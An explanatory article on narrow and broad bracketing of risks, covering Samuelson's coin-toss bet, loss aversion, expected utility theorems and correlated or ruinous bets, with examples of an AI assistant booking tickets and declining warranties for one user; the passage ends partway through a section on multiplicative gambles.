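# Narrow and broad bracketing of risks by an AI assistant that makes many decisions for one person

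## Judging risks one at a time or together

Choice bracketing, a topic in behavioral economics and decision theory, concerns whether a person who faces many choices judges them one by one or as a set. The difference matters a good deal when outcomes are uncertain, because people often turn down a single risk but welcome a collection of the same risks.

The standard example is a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered some colleagues at lunch, which he recalled in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). They could call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One of them, a distinguished scholar, declined because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain," but said he would gladly play if Samuelson promised him a hundred such tosses. Samuelson thought the two answers inconsistent and proved a theorem to that effect. Other economists have found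 the refusal of the single toss stranger than the willingness to take a hundred. Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler joked that a good lawyer could have anyone who refused the hundred tosses declared legally insane, a remark the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson quotes in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*.

### Brackets, losses and the arithmetic of the bet

The term "choice bracketing" comes from *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999). A bracket is the set of choices whose outcomes a person adds up before evaluating them. People bracket narrowly when they evaluate each choice alone, and broadly when they evaluate the combined outcome of many choices. The idea also applies well outside gambling. Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, use the example of dessert, where each helping may seem worth its calories on the night but a dessert after every meal may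 not. Read and colleagues concluded that broad bracketing generally leaves people better off because it takes all the consequences into account, and that people often fail to do it when they could. They also argued that narrower bracketing leads to better decisions in some situations.

The colleague's feeling about the $100 is now called loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss depends on the reference point, the level from which the person measures it. For the coin toss, this is presumably the money he had when he sat down to lunch. The loss-aversion coefficient, written λ (lambda), is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. A common value is 2.25.

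Suppose λ is 2.25 and nothing else distorts the person's judgment, so that a dollar gained counts as +1, a dollar lost counts as −2.25, and every probability counts at face value. One toss is then worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5

and the person refuses it. Two tosses together have three possible totals. Two wins bring $400 (probability one quarter), a win and a loss bring $100 (one half), and two losses cost $200 (one quarter). The pair is worth

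0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.25 × 200 = +37.5

and the same person accepts it. All of the improvement comes from the case with one win and one loss. Someone who judges the tosses separately records a gain of 200 and a loss that weighs 225, which leaves her at −25. Someone who adds first sees $100 more than she started with, and no loss at all.

The effect grows quickly with the number of tosses:

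| Tosses | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Worst case | Value if judged singly | Value if judged together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | −$100 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| 2 | $100 | 25% | −$200 | −25 | +37.5 |
| 10 | $500 | 17% | −$1,000 | −125 | about +454 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.04% | −$10,000 | −1,250 | about +5,000 |

λ is 2.25 in every row. Only the bracket differs between the last two columns. With a hundred tosses, 34 wins are enough to come out ahead, and overall losses are so improbable that weighting them 2.25 times takes only about 19 cents off the value of the bundle. The worst case does keep growing, though, and Samuelson insisted that a tiny chance of a very large loss still has to count for something.

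The figure of 2.25 is the median that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated in *Advances in Prospect Theory* from the choices of only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In their full model, each extra dollar also matters slightly less as amounts grow, and people give small probabilities too much weight. The calculations above leave out both effects. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the students what prize would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202, so the typical student would have narrowly turned down Samuelson's bet, which offered $200.

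The single toss breaks even at exactly λ = 2, which seems close to people's typical loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. At that mean, the toss is worth about +2, so the person narrowly accepts it. In the working paper of the same title, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) reported that nearly 94 percent of the raw estimates lie above 1, so some loss aversion is typical, but the median is only 1.69. Many people would therefore take the bet, and 2.25 is best read as an illustrative value for a fairly cautious person.

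Samuelson's colleague told him that he would also refuse a sequence of two tosses. We can't tell from his answers whether he was adding the two together or judging each one singly while considering the hundred tosses together. If he was adding them, his λ must have been above 3, the break-even point for two tosses. (Three tosses break even at λ = 5, so someone with a λ of 4 would refuse two and accept three.) If he was judging them singly, his refusals fit any λ above 2.

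All of this depends on the tosses being independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. If both bets are on the same side of the same toss, the total is either +$400 or −$200, the pair is worth −25, and even a broad bracketer rejects it. If one bet is on heads and the other on tails, she wins $200 and loses $100 however the coin lands. Her profit of $100 is certain, but a narrow bracketer with the same λ would reject both bets.

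Broad bracketing can also discourage risk-taking, because adding up the outcomes makes bad bets look worse as well as making good bets look better. Webb and Shu offered people a choice between a small certain loss and a gamble that would lose more on average, such as a sure loss of $2 or sixty plays with an average total loss of about $4. People mostly chose the gamble when they read a description of a single play and the number of plays. When they saw the spread of possible totals instead, they mostly switched to the certain loss.

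The bracket can also narrow again after the decision, when a person sees the outcomes one at a time. *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) used the phrase "myopic loss aversion" for loss aversion combined with frequent, separate evaluation of outcomes, and offered it as an explanation of why investors demand so much extra return for holding stocks. Benartzi and Thaler found that Samuelson's colleague, if given a λ of 2.5, should refuse one toss but accept two, as long as he did not have to watch them played out. If he watched, he would feel each loss as it happened and go back to judging the tosses singly. They therefore distinguished how far ahead a person plans from how often that person evaluates the results. A young saver may be investing for a retirement thirty years away and still feel each quarter's gain or loss when the fund's letter arrives.

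### Expected utility and risk neutrality

Loss aversion describes how people choose, whereas expected utility theory is the orthodox account of how a rational person should choose. In this theory, each possible outcome of an option has a number, its utility. The rational choice is the option with the highest sum after each utility is multiplied by the probability of its outcome.

The theory leaves room for caution about money. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 50 percent chance of £300, although the gamble averages £150. That is consistent with expected utility theory if the first £100 adds more utility than the next £200 would. (The sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a gamble is the gamble's certainty equivalent; hers is below £100.)

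Expected utility theory has no obvious place for a reference point. In its usual economic form, it attaches utility to the person's total wealth, so $100 has the same effect on utility whether she thinks of it as a loss avoided or a gain received. This also builds broad bracketing into the theory, because the value of any one bet depends on everything else she holds. Samuelson's theorem belongs to this framework. It shows that anyone who would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series. Stefánsson observes that no theory proposed as a standard of rational choice allows for loss aversion, though he does not think it obviously unreasonable in a planner who decides on behalf of a whole population.

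A risk-neutral chooser ranks options only by their average outcome. She takes the single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, which averages +$50. Bracketing makes no difference to her choices, since the average total of several bets equals the sum of their averages.

Broad bracketing determines which risks a person adds together, but leaves their attitude to the total unchanged. It therefore differs from risk neutrality, although the two recommend the same thing over a hundred good independent bets. They can disagree when the bets are less favorable. For example, ten tosses that each win $120 or lose $100 have an average total of +$100, so a risk-neutral chooser accepts them. A broad bracketer with λ = 2.25 values the same bundle at about −22 and refuses. The distinction matters for the design of AI systems. Thoma points out that the standard approach specifies a goal and has the system maximize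 its expected attainment, which amounts to risk neutrality about that goal, and that few people in the field acknowledge this as a choice.

### An assistant that sees all the choices

People have a reasonable excuse for bracketing narrowly. Fully broad bracketing would mean weighing each choice together with every other risky choice in a person's life, and nobody can keep track of that many.

An AI assistant that books, insures, buys and invests for one person has much less of an excuse. The choices all pass through it, and the addition is trivial. Suppose it arranges twenty trips a year. A refundable ticket costs $300, a non-refundable one costs $250, and each trip has a one-in-ten chance of falling through. With the refundable ticket as the reference point, the cheaper ticket gains $50 nine times in ten and loses $250 one time in ten. It comes out $20 ahead on average, but to a traveler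 with a λ of 2.25 it is worth

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 2.25 × 250 = −11.25

and if the assistant asks about each trip separately, she will choose the refundable ticket twenty times. Over the year the cheap tickets would save her $400 on average. They would leave her out of pocket in about 13 percent of years, and judged as a single total they are worth about +345 to her, with her own λ. (This treats the cancellations as independent. One long illness could wipe out a whole season of trips.)

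Should the assistant buy the cheap tickets and, more generally, judge risks by their total even when the person would refuse each one? The arithmetic favors judging the total, even if she cares about losses as much as before. But she has refused, or would refuse, every one of these purchases, and it is not obvious that her preference about the whole year should override her preferences about the individual trips. She will also live through the cancellations one at a time, like the colleague made to watch his tosses. The assistant's bracket also covers only what it handles, and it may know about the tickets and the insurance but not about a shaky job or a loan to a brother.

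### One person's many decisions, or many people's single decisions

A company whose assistant serves a hundred people could add up one toss for each of them instead of a hundred tosses for one user. The average total would still be $5,000, and the chance of an overall loss would still be 0.04 percent. But each user would face the same single bet that the colleague refused. About fifty of them would lose $100, and the other users' winnings would do nothing for them.

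Samuelson also argued that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles the range of its possible losses. The risk to each owner of the company falls when more owners divide the same risks among themselves. He suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses, each to win $2 or lose $1. Their average gain of $50 and largest possible loss of $100 match those of the single full-sized toss, but the chance of any loss is only 0.04 percent. A hundred users who each took one full-sized toss and agreed to split the proceeds would each be in the same position. Without that agreement, each user would still bear the full risk of one toss, whatever their combined results.

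Adding up gains and losses across people may still be right when the decision-maker is responsible for all of them. Stefánsson describes a physician considering a treatment that is equally likely to lower a patient's wellbeing by one unit or raise it by two. With a single patient, a moderately cautious physician might reasonably withhold the treatment. With a hundred patients and independent outcomes, the expected gain is 50 units and a net loss is almost impossible, so Stefánsson thinks that even a moderately cautious physician should give it. He grants that this would still be wrong under some moral theories, such as those that always give priority to whoever could end up worst off.

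Whether the system should judge risks one at a time or together therefore depends largely on whose standpoint it should take. Thoma calls an artificial agent that decides on behalf of a human a "moral proxy", and asks which human that is. It could be the individual user, who may reasonably be cautious because choices like those in her examples, a rescue decision and a dangerous moment on the road, come up perhaps once in a lifetime. Or it could be the designer or regulator, who settles thousands of such choices at once and for whom, she argues, only risk neutrality makes sense.

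A personal assistant has features of both sides of that division. It acts for one user, which makes it a low-level proxy in Thoma's terms, but it makes hundreds of risky choices for that user, and the same traveler gets the savings from the good trips and pays for the cancelled ones.

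## Theorems about accepting many bets that are refused singly

Samuelson thought he could show that his colleague was inconsistent because the colleague had assured him that he believed in expected utility theory. Under Samuelson's theorem, a person who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth she could reach during a series of independent copies of it must also refuse the series. This condition is demanding for a hundred tosses, because she must refuse the single toss at every wealth level she could have before the last toss, from $9,900 below her present wealth to $19,800 above it.

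### Working back from the last bet

Imagine that she has played 99 tosses and has one left. Whatever her wealth is by then, she expects more utility from stopping than from tossing again, because the condition covers every level she could have reached. A series of 99 tosses is therefore better for her than a series of 100. The same reasoning makes 98 better than 99, and so on down to none. If w₀ is her present wealth, wₖ her wealth after k tosses and u her utility function, then

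u(w₀) > E[u(w₁)] > E[u(w₂)] > … > E[u(w₁₀₀)]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. Each extra toss makes the bundle worse.

The colleague had appealed to the law of large numbers, but that law concerns the average gain per toss, and her utility depends on the total. Over a hundred tosses, the spread (standard deviation) of the average falls from $150 to $15, while that of the total rises to $1,500. Overall losses are rare, but "Epsilon ain't zero," as Samuelson put it, and expected utility still includes the utility of those losses. Philosophers who argue from long-run averages to risk neutrality face the same problem.

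A person with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) shows how much a tiny probability can matter. CARA is a form of utility under which attitudes to a given bet do not change with wealth, so if she refuses the toss once she refuses it at every level. Her utility from a gain of x dollars is −e^(−rx), where a higher r means more caution. She refuses the toss when

0.5 × e^(−200r) + 0.5 × e^(100r) > 1

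which happens when r is above about 0.0048. For n independent tosses the left side is simply multiplied by itself n times, so it stays above 1. At r = 0.005, one toss is as bad for her as losing $1.65, and a hundred tosses are as bad as losing $165. She would pay that much to avoid a bundle that gains $5,000 on average and loses money about four times in ten thousand. The harm in this calculation comes mostly from runs of around 82 losses in a hundred, and the chance of losing at least that many is about one in 30 billion.

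The proof is sound, but one can run the argument in either direction. Someone who finds it absurd to refuse the hundred tosses can conclude that nobody should refuse the single toss at all those wealth levels. (Matthew Rabin's later calibration theorem exploits the same kind of tension.)

Samuelson also considered a rule that would vindicate his colleague: choose whatever will more probably leave you better off. The rule recommends the hundred tosses, but also two tosses, which the colleague refused, and a bet with a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 percent chance of losing a million. Worse, its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose bet X is slightly more likely than not to bring a small gain, and otherwise brings a large loss, while bet Z is slightly more likely than not to bring a small loss, and otherwise brings a large gain. The rule ranks X above doing nothing and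 doing nothing above Z. Yet if X and Z are independent, Z turns out better about three times in four, so the rule also ranks Z above X.

### Exceptions within expected utility theory

Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying his theorem too broadly. A long series of tosses may be worth taking if single tosses become acceptable at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth do not carry an infinite penalty.

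A utility function with a kink gives a simple example. Suppose a woman has $50,000, each dollar above that level adds one unit of utility, and each dollar below it subtracts 2.25. She refuses one toss and accepts two, by the same arithmetic as a loss-averse person with λ = 2.25. But the kink stays at $50,000 when her wealth changes, so she is maximizing expected utility. She refuses a single toss only when her wealth is within $20 of the kink. After one toss she has $50,200 or $49,900, and at either level she would accept another, so the backward argument fails at its first step.

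Samuelson had thought of this too. His friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, defined a coward as someone who won't bet at two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side. Samuelson wrote that a man with such a kink in his utility function might escape the charge, but Ulam could give him a dollar to move him off the kink and then test his courage again. In the example above, it would take a little over $20. An expected-utility defense of the colleague along these lines therefore works only if the kink happened to be almost exactly at his wealth on the day of the lunch.

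Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, credits Lars Tyge Nielsen (1985) and Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel (1983) with counterexamples that use kinks. Nielsen and others also looked for general conditions under which someone who refuses one good bet will accept a large enough number of them. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, found the most general conditions and concluded that accepting a series of good bets is "both consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual." Whelan summarizes these conditions as requiring a limit to the utility a person can lose and no limit to the utility she can gain.

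In *Proper Risk Aversion* (1987), John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser asked which utility functions never lead someone to refuse one bet but accept many like it. They called risk aversion "proper" if bearing one unattractive risk can never make another, independent one attractive. The exponential, logarithmic and power functions that economists use most are all proper. Someone with one of these functions who refuses one toss must also refuse a hundred, even if she would accept a single toss if she were richer. Samuelson's condition is therefore sufficient for his conclusion but not necessary.

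Whelan's calculations show this for people whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer, which economists regard as the normal case. With a power utility function and a relative risk aversion of 2, a person needs $401 to accept Samuelson's toss, $435 to accept two together, $580 for five and $1,103 for eleven. Someone with $410 would therefore accept one toss but refuse a pair. The effect does not last as more tosses are added. Eleven straight losses would cost $1,100, so almost anyone who could pay for them would accept eleven tosses.

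Whelan also offers a general proof for small bets, but it is less convincing than the calculations. It uses a second-order approximation to the utility function, under which a person who is indifferent to one bet always refuses two. But a person with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) who is indifferent to one bet is exactly indifferent to any number of them, so the approximation is too coarse to settle which way the threshold moves.

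The dollar thresholds are very low. Whelan suggests counting a person's future earnings as part of her wealth, which would put nearly everyone far above the thresholds. Someone with $10,001 would need a relative risk aversion above 48 to refuse one toss and above 8.5 to refuse a hundred, and empirical estimates are well below both figures. Prices have risen about tenfold since 1960, so the toss was roughly $2,000 against $1,000 in today's money. Even so, the colleague's refusal of the single toss is much harder to explain with expected utility theory than his willingness to take a hundred.

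Another exception applies to people who can stop when they like. Whelan cites Christian Gollier's 1996 finding that a person whose risk aversion falls with wealth may accept a bet as the start of an optional series even though she would refuse it alone. With the same utility function, a person with $395 refuses one toss, and refuses two if she must play both. But she accepts one toss with the option of a second. If she wins, she has $595 and wants to continue, and if she loses, she has $295 and stops. An assistant that makes its decisions over a year usually has this option, whereas Samuelson held his colleague to all 100 bets.

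### Preferences outside the theory

All of these exceptions relax Samuelson's condition within expected utility theory. *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles* (University of Toronto, 1987) instead kept the condition and replaced expected utility with more general theories of preference. It showed that under these theories a risk-averse person may accept many independent copies of a gamble that she would refuse singly at any initial wealth, so the intuition behind the colleague's answer can be correct.

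Loss aversion with a moving reference point is an example. A person with λ = 2.25 whose reference point is always her current wealth refuses the single toss at any level of wealth but accepts two as a bundle. After the first toss, however, she measures the second from her new wealth and refuses it. If she foresees this and can withdraw at any time, she sees the first toss as a single bet and refuses it too, by the same backward reasoning as in Samuelson's proof. She benefits from the bundle only if she commits to it in advance or keeps her original reference point until the last toss.

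### Separate choices that add up to a dominated one

Samuelson's theorem is a problem for people who judge single bets and bundles differently, but another theorem is a problem for people who judge every bet singly. It uses stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a higher chance for some. Preferring the dominated gamble is hard to defend for anyone who wants more money and cares only about how much she ends up with.

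Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that any narrow bracketer without CARA preferences will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions. Samuelson's toss is enough to build a case. Suppose a narrow bracketer with λ = 2.25 receives two offers on the same day:

- She can take Samuelson's toss, which wins $200 or loses $100, or do nothing.
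- She can take $149 for certain, or a separate coin toss that pays $300 or nothing.

She turns down Samuelson's toss, which is worth −12.5 to her. She accepts the other toss over the sure $149, because no loss is possible and the average is $150. Together, these choices give her an even chance of $300 or nothing. The opposite choices would have given her $149 plus Samuelson's toss, which is an even chance of $349 or $49. That is $49 more in either case, with the same risk.

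The trick depends on her risk premium, which is the average outcome of a gamble minus its certainty equivalent. Her premium for Samuelson's toss is about $56. Adding $100 to both outcomes makes it the toss for $300 or nothing, for which her premium is zero. She therefore pays a lot to avoid one risk and accepts an equal risk elsewhere for almost no compensation. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that such a pair of offers exists whenever adding a fixed sum to every outcome changes the premium, and that the amount wasted can be arbitrarily close to the size of the change. If every amount in the example were a hundred times larger, she would give up $4,900, although they add that people are less likely to bracket narrowly when the stakes are very large.

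Rabin and Weizsäcker also considered a person who brackets partly broadly and partly narrowly, giving some weight to her total and some to each outcome separately. If her utility function is not CARA, even a very small weight on the separate outcomes can lead her to choose a dominated combination.

CARA preferences are an exception because adding a fixed sum never changes the risk premium. The certainty equivalent of two independent gambles is then the sum of their separate certainty equivalents, so judging them together gives the same answer as judging them apart. Risk neutrality, with a premium of zero everywhere, is the limiting case. But the answers can differ when the gambles are correlated. A cautious CARA chooser who judges each bet singly would still refuse the earlier pair of bets on opposite sides of one toss.

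How much this matters in practice depends on how often such pairs come up, which the theorem does not establish. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that one bad pair among many varied decisions is enough to make the whole set dominated. An assistant making hundreds of decisions is therefore more likely to end up with a dominated set than a person making two. In their laboratory test with real money, 28 percent of participants chose a dominated combination.

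A defender of narrow bracketing can reply that people care about more than the final sum. Someone who is affected by good and bad news as it arrives may have reason to treat risks separately when they resolve at different times. Rabin and Weizsäcker accept this for risks spread over time, but not for their own experiment, where people learned all the outcomes together. The reply has some force for the traveler in the previous section, whose cancellations come one by one over a year, but much less if the assistant shows her only the annual total.

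### Brackets that cover some decisions and leave out others

A real assistant's bracketing will fall somewhere between fully narrow and fully broad. It might judge flights and insurance together and leave investments to someone else. Ke and Zhang (2026) model this intermediate case in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*. In their model, a person divides her sources of income into brackets, works out the certainty equivalent of the total within each bracket, and adds up the certainty equivalents.

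They find that when the sources may be correlated, only a single bracket guarantees that a person avoids dominated choices. (A risk-neutral person counts as having a single bracket however she divides her income, because the division doesn't change her choices.) When the sources are independent, the only other way to guarantee this is to use the same CARA function in every bracket. This extends Rabin and Weizsäcker's exception from fully separate evaluation to any grouping.

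Ke and Zhang also prove that a person avoids dominated choices over a given set of income sources exactly when all of those sources fall within one bracket, so coarser brackets make dominance easier to satisfy. If the two offers in the example above came under one bracket, she would compare the totals and take the extra $49. If one offer came from a travel account and the other from an investment account that the assistant does not handle, she would still lose the $49, however well the assistant combined the flights with the insurance.

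This result supports widening the assistant's bracket even when the bracket cannot include everything. However, the result is about which mistakes are possible and does not estimate how much money is at stake. A slightly wider bracket may make no difference to the decisions a particular person faces.

Ke and Zhang also found that people who bracket narrowly, and whose risk aversion falls as their gains grow, prefer income from one source to income with the same overall distribution from several independent sources. They judge each piece as though the other income did not exist, so they are more cautious about it than they would be about the whole. Finer brackets make this preference stronger. A client with these preferences might pay extra to have her income arrive through a single account, although the total would be no safer.

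### Risks the person already carries

So far the argument for taking a small bet has depended on combining it with other bets. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show that the uncertainty already present in a person's finances can also justify taking it. Her wealth next year depends on markets, health and employment whether or not she accepts a coin toss, so the relevant comparison is between that uncertain wealth alone and that wealth plus the toss.

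Their theorem compares the riskiness of a bet with the size of an independent background risk, both measured in dollars. The riskiness of a bet is 1/r, where r is the coefficient of risk aversion of a CARA chooser who is indifferent to it. For Samuelson's toss, this is about $208. The size of the background risk measures how slowly the probability of bad outcomes declines. If the size is $1,000, the probability density falls by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, with each $1,000 decrease in wealth. If a bet has a positive average and its riskiness is no greater than the size of the background risk, accepting the bet stochastically dominates refusing it.

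Suppose a person's wealth next year follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $2,000. Taking the toss lowers her chance of ending more than $5,000 below the midpoint from 1.46 percent to 1.41 percent, because the toss is slightly more likely to lift her above that level by winning $200 than to drop her below it by losing $100. It also lowers her chance of ending below any other level of wealth.

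For each fifty-fifty bet, the table gives the standard deviation of background wealth that is enough to make the bet dominant. The figures for Samuelson's toss come from applying the theorem, and the others are from Mu and colleagues. The normal column assumes that wealth averages $100,000 and that the law stops it from falling below zero.

| Win / lose | Laplace | Logistic | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
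| $11 / $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| $200 / $100 (Samuelson's toss) | $294 | $377 | $4,563 |
| $110 / $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $1,100 / $1,000 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

For comparison, Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 invested in an S&P 500 index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. The Laplace and logistic thresholds also hold for any number of independent copies of a bet, because adding each copy improves on what came before.

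The result covers nearly every theory of choice under risk, including prospect theory, because it assumes only that people respect dominance. Mu and colleagues conclude that with realistic background risk no theory can combine caution about small good bets, respect for dominance, and attention to the background risk. Since caution about small bets is common and few people would defend dominated choices, they infer that people leave the background out. (A CARA chooser who refuses Samuelson's toss is no exception. Against a Laplace risk above the threshold, her expected utility is minus infinity with or without the toss.)

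An assistant may not know that its user has a shaky job or has lent money to a brother. This theorem suggests that not knowing about such risks is not in itself a reason for caution about small, favorable, independent bets, because those risks make the bets easier to justify. But the bets must be independent of the unseen risks. If losing her job would also force the traveler to cancel her trips, she loses money on her non-refundable tickets in the years when she can least afford it, and the theorem no longer applies. Without a floor on wealth, the theorem also fails for background risks with thin tails, such as the normal distribution.

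### The cost of computing everything together

Three hundred yes-or-no decisions can combine in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, too many for any computer to check. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asked whether a cleverer method could always find the best combination. Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

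The main theorem assumes that P ≠ NP and that a chooser maximizes expected utility, does so tractably whatever the options, and treats all sources of income as interchangeable. The chooser's utility function must then be a sum of separate functions, one for each decision, which amounts to narrow bracketing. A chooser who cares only about total income must also be risk neutral, because only a risk-neutral utility function over the total can be written as such a sum.

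The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of gambles. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false," and the task is to make as many of them true as possible. For each letter, Camara creates a choice between a "true" gamble and a "false" gamble. A single random draw picks a clause, and a gamble pays out if its answer makes that clause true. For a person who needs only one payout, the best set of gambles is also the best solution to the puzzle. A quick method for choosing gambles would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, which no method can do if P ≠ NP.

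That assumption has been neither proved nor disproved. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88 percent of theoretical computer scientists believed it. When the decisions are not interchangeable, a chooser can sometimes do better than narrow bracketing and still decide quickly. In one of Camara's examples, a person's purchases depend on where she lives but not on one another. For each city, she can plan each purchase separately, then choose among the cities.

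The main theorem is only a modest obstacle for a personal assistant. The gambles in its proof all depend on the same random draw, whereas many household risks are close to independent. The theorem also concerns finding the exact best combination in every case. Camara notes that comparing three complete options is tractable even when utility cannot be split into separate parts. For many goals, approximate methods can also guarantee a decent share of the best result, though some of the resulting choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory. To compare twenty refundable tickets with twenty cheap ones, the assistant needs to consider only 21 possible numbers of cancelled trips.

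## Calculations of when many good bets together are still dangerous

The short calculation that works for twenty plane tickets also works for extended warranties. Suppose a shop offers a household a $60 warranty on each of twenty purchases, and each item has an 8 percent chance of needing a $400 repair that the warranty would cover. With buying the warranty as the reference point, declining one gains $60 if the item survives and loses $340 if it breaks. To a person with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, declining is worth

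0.92 × 60 − 2.25 × 0.08 × 340 = −6

so if she judges each offer alone, she buys all twenty warranties.

Together they cost $1,200, and the repairs would cost $640 on average, so an assistant that declined all twenty would save her $560 on average. She would end up worse off only if four or more items broke, and the chance of that is about 7 percent. With the same λ, declining all twenty as a bundle is worth about +513 to her.

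That figure assumes that the items break independently, she can pay for each repair when it comes, and the amounts are small compared with her wealth. It also assumes that she will make all twenty purchases and that the chance of a repair really is 8 percent.

### Risks with a common cause

Let σ² be the variance of one bet and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two, which is 0 for independent bets and 1 for bets that always turn out alike. The variance of the total is the sum of each bet's own variance and the covariance of every ordered pair. With n bets there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the total has variance

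nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a hundred bets, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance 10.9 times as large. The table shows the effect on a hundred of Samuelson's tosses. The average total is $5,000 in every row. The last two rows use a normal approximation.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of total | Chance of a net loss | Value with λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,500 | 0.04% | about +5,000 |
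| 0.1 | $4,950 | 16% | about +4,500 |
| 0.3 | $8,310 | 27% | about +3,250 |

Taking more bets would hardly reduce the chance of a net loss, which levels off near 15 percent at a correlation of 0.1. She would still accept the bundle in all three rows because the average gain is so large. Stefánsson notes that, in general, how much correlation a cautious person can tolerate depends on both the bets and the degree of caution.

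The danger also depends on more than the correlation. Suppose that each bet has a 66 percent chance of winning in half of all years and a 34 percent chance in the other half, the bad years. The correlation is again 0.1, but the chance of a net loss is about 23 percent. If the two chances are 77 and 23 percent, the correlation is 0.3 and she loses money in almost every bad year, so in nearly half of all years.

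Many household risks share a cause. A flood can ruin several appliances at once, and a recession can hit her job, her investments and the value of her house. Stefánsson gives an example from public policy: if lifting Covid-19 restrictions on preschools turns out badly, lifting them on high schools probably will too, and vice versa. He also notes that if the result of one risk teaches a planner a lot about the next, the two may not be independent enough to pool.

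Suppose the warranties cover power surges, and there is a 2 percent chance of a surge that damages all twenty items. Suppose also that other breakdowns are rarer than before, so each item's total chance of needing a repair is still 8 percent. The chance that declining the warranties leaves her worse off falls from 7 percent to 5 percent. But she now has a 2 percent chance of losing $6,800, which was practically impossible when the items broke independently. An assistant that looked only at the chance of a net loss would rate the plan as safer than before.

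### A limited cushion

The chance of being behind after a hundred tosses leaves out what happens along the way. Suppose she has $300 for Samuelson's tosses and must stop if she loses it all. Let y be the chance that an unlimited series of tosses ever takes her $100 below where she started. Half the time, the first toss does so immediately. Otherwise she is $200 ahead and has to fall by $100 three times over, which has a chance of y³. Therefore

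y = ½ + ½y³, or y³ − 2y + 1 = 0

This factors into (y − 1)(y² + y − 1) = 0. The root y = 1 applies only to bets whose average gain is zero or negative, so y is the other root between 0 and 1, about 0.618. To lose $300 she must fall by $100 three times, so her chance of running out is 0.618³, or about 24 percent. If she starts with $1,000, the chance is 0.618¹⁰, or about 0.8 percent.

*Gambler's ruin probability* (Katriel, 2012) gives a general formula for the chance of ruin from favorable bets. In the simplest case, where a bet can lose at most one unit, the chance of ruin is a single root raised to the power of the cushion. The formula needs more roots when larger losses are possible, but the chance of ruin still falls exponentially as the cushion grows.

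Someone who starts with $300 and can't borrow has a 24 percent chance of running out of money before finishing a hundred tosses, and more than nine-tenths of that risk comes in the first twenty. If she could borrow to cover early losses, she would have only a 0.04 percent chance of being behind after all hundred. Reducing the stakes so that each toss wins $20 or loses $10 lowers the chance of running out of money to about one in two million, even without borrowing.

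The chance of ruin equals e raised to minus the cushion divided by 208, where $208 is the toss's approximate riskiness from the discussion of background risk. Other bets can be compared quickly by replacing 208 with their own riskiness. A fifty-fifty bet to win $110 or lose $100 has a riskiness of about $1,100, so a $1,000 cushion runs out roughly 40 percent of the time. Bets with a thin margin need a much larger cushion, even when the possible loss is the same.

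Jason Collins, who writes about behavioral economics, simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and tossed a coin a hundred times, winning $50 or losing $40 each time. At the end, 87 percent were ahead, and the average balance across all 10,000 was $609. But 54 percent had fallen below zero at some point, and many of the eventual winners would have had to stop if nobody had lent them money.

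Broad bracketing can make someone more cautious about a bet that could end the series. Stefánsson imagines a planner offered a gamble with an even chance of a small gain or of never being able to accept another gamble. A planner who looks only two gambles ahead might take it, but one who looks a hundred ahead should refuse. If she has a hundred of Samuelson's tosses left, losing the chance to play them costs her $5,000 on average, so an even chance of winning $200 could not make up for an even chance of that loss.

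### Stakes that grow and shrink with wealth

So far, the stakes have been fixed in dollars. When a person reinvests everything, each result changes the size of the next bet, so gains and losses multiply. *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (2025) identifies this as a case where the usual rule of adding gambles together fails.

The standard example is a coin toss that adds 50 percent to her wealth on heads and removes 40 percent on tails. Average wealth grows by 5 percent per toss. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90, so over a long series her wealth typically shrinks by about 5 percent per toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, but three of the four are losses.

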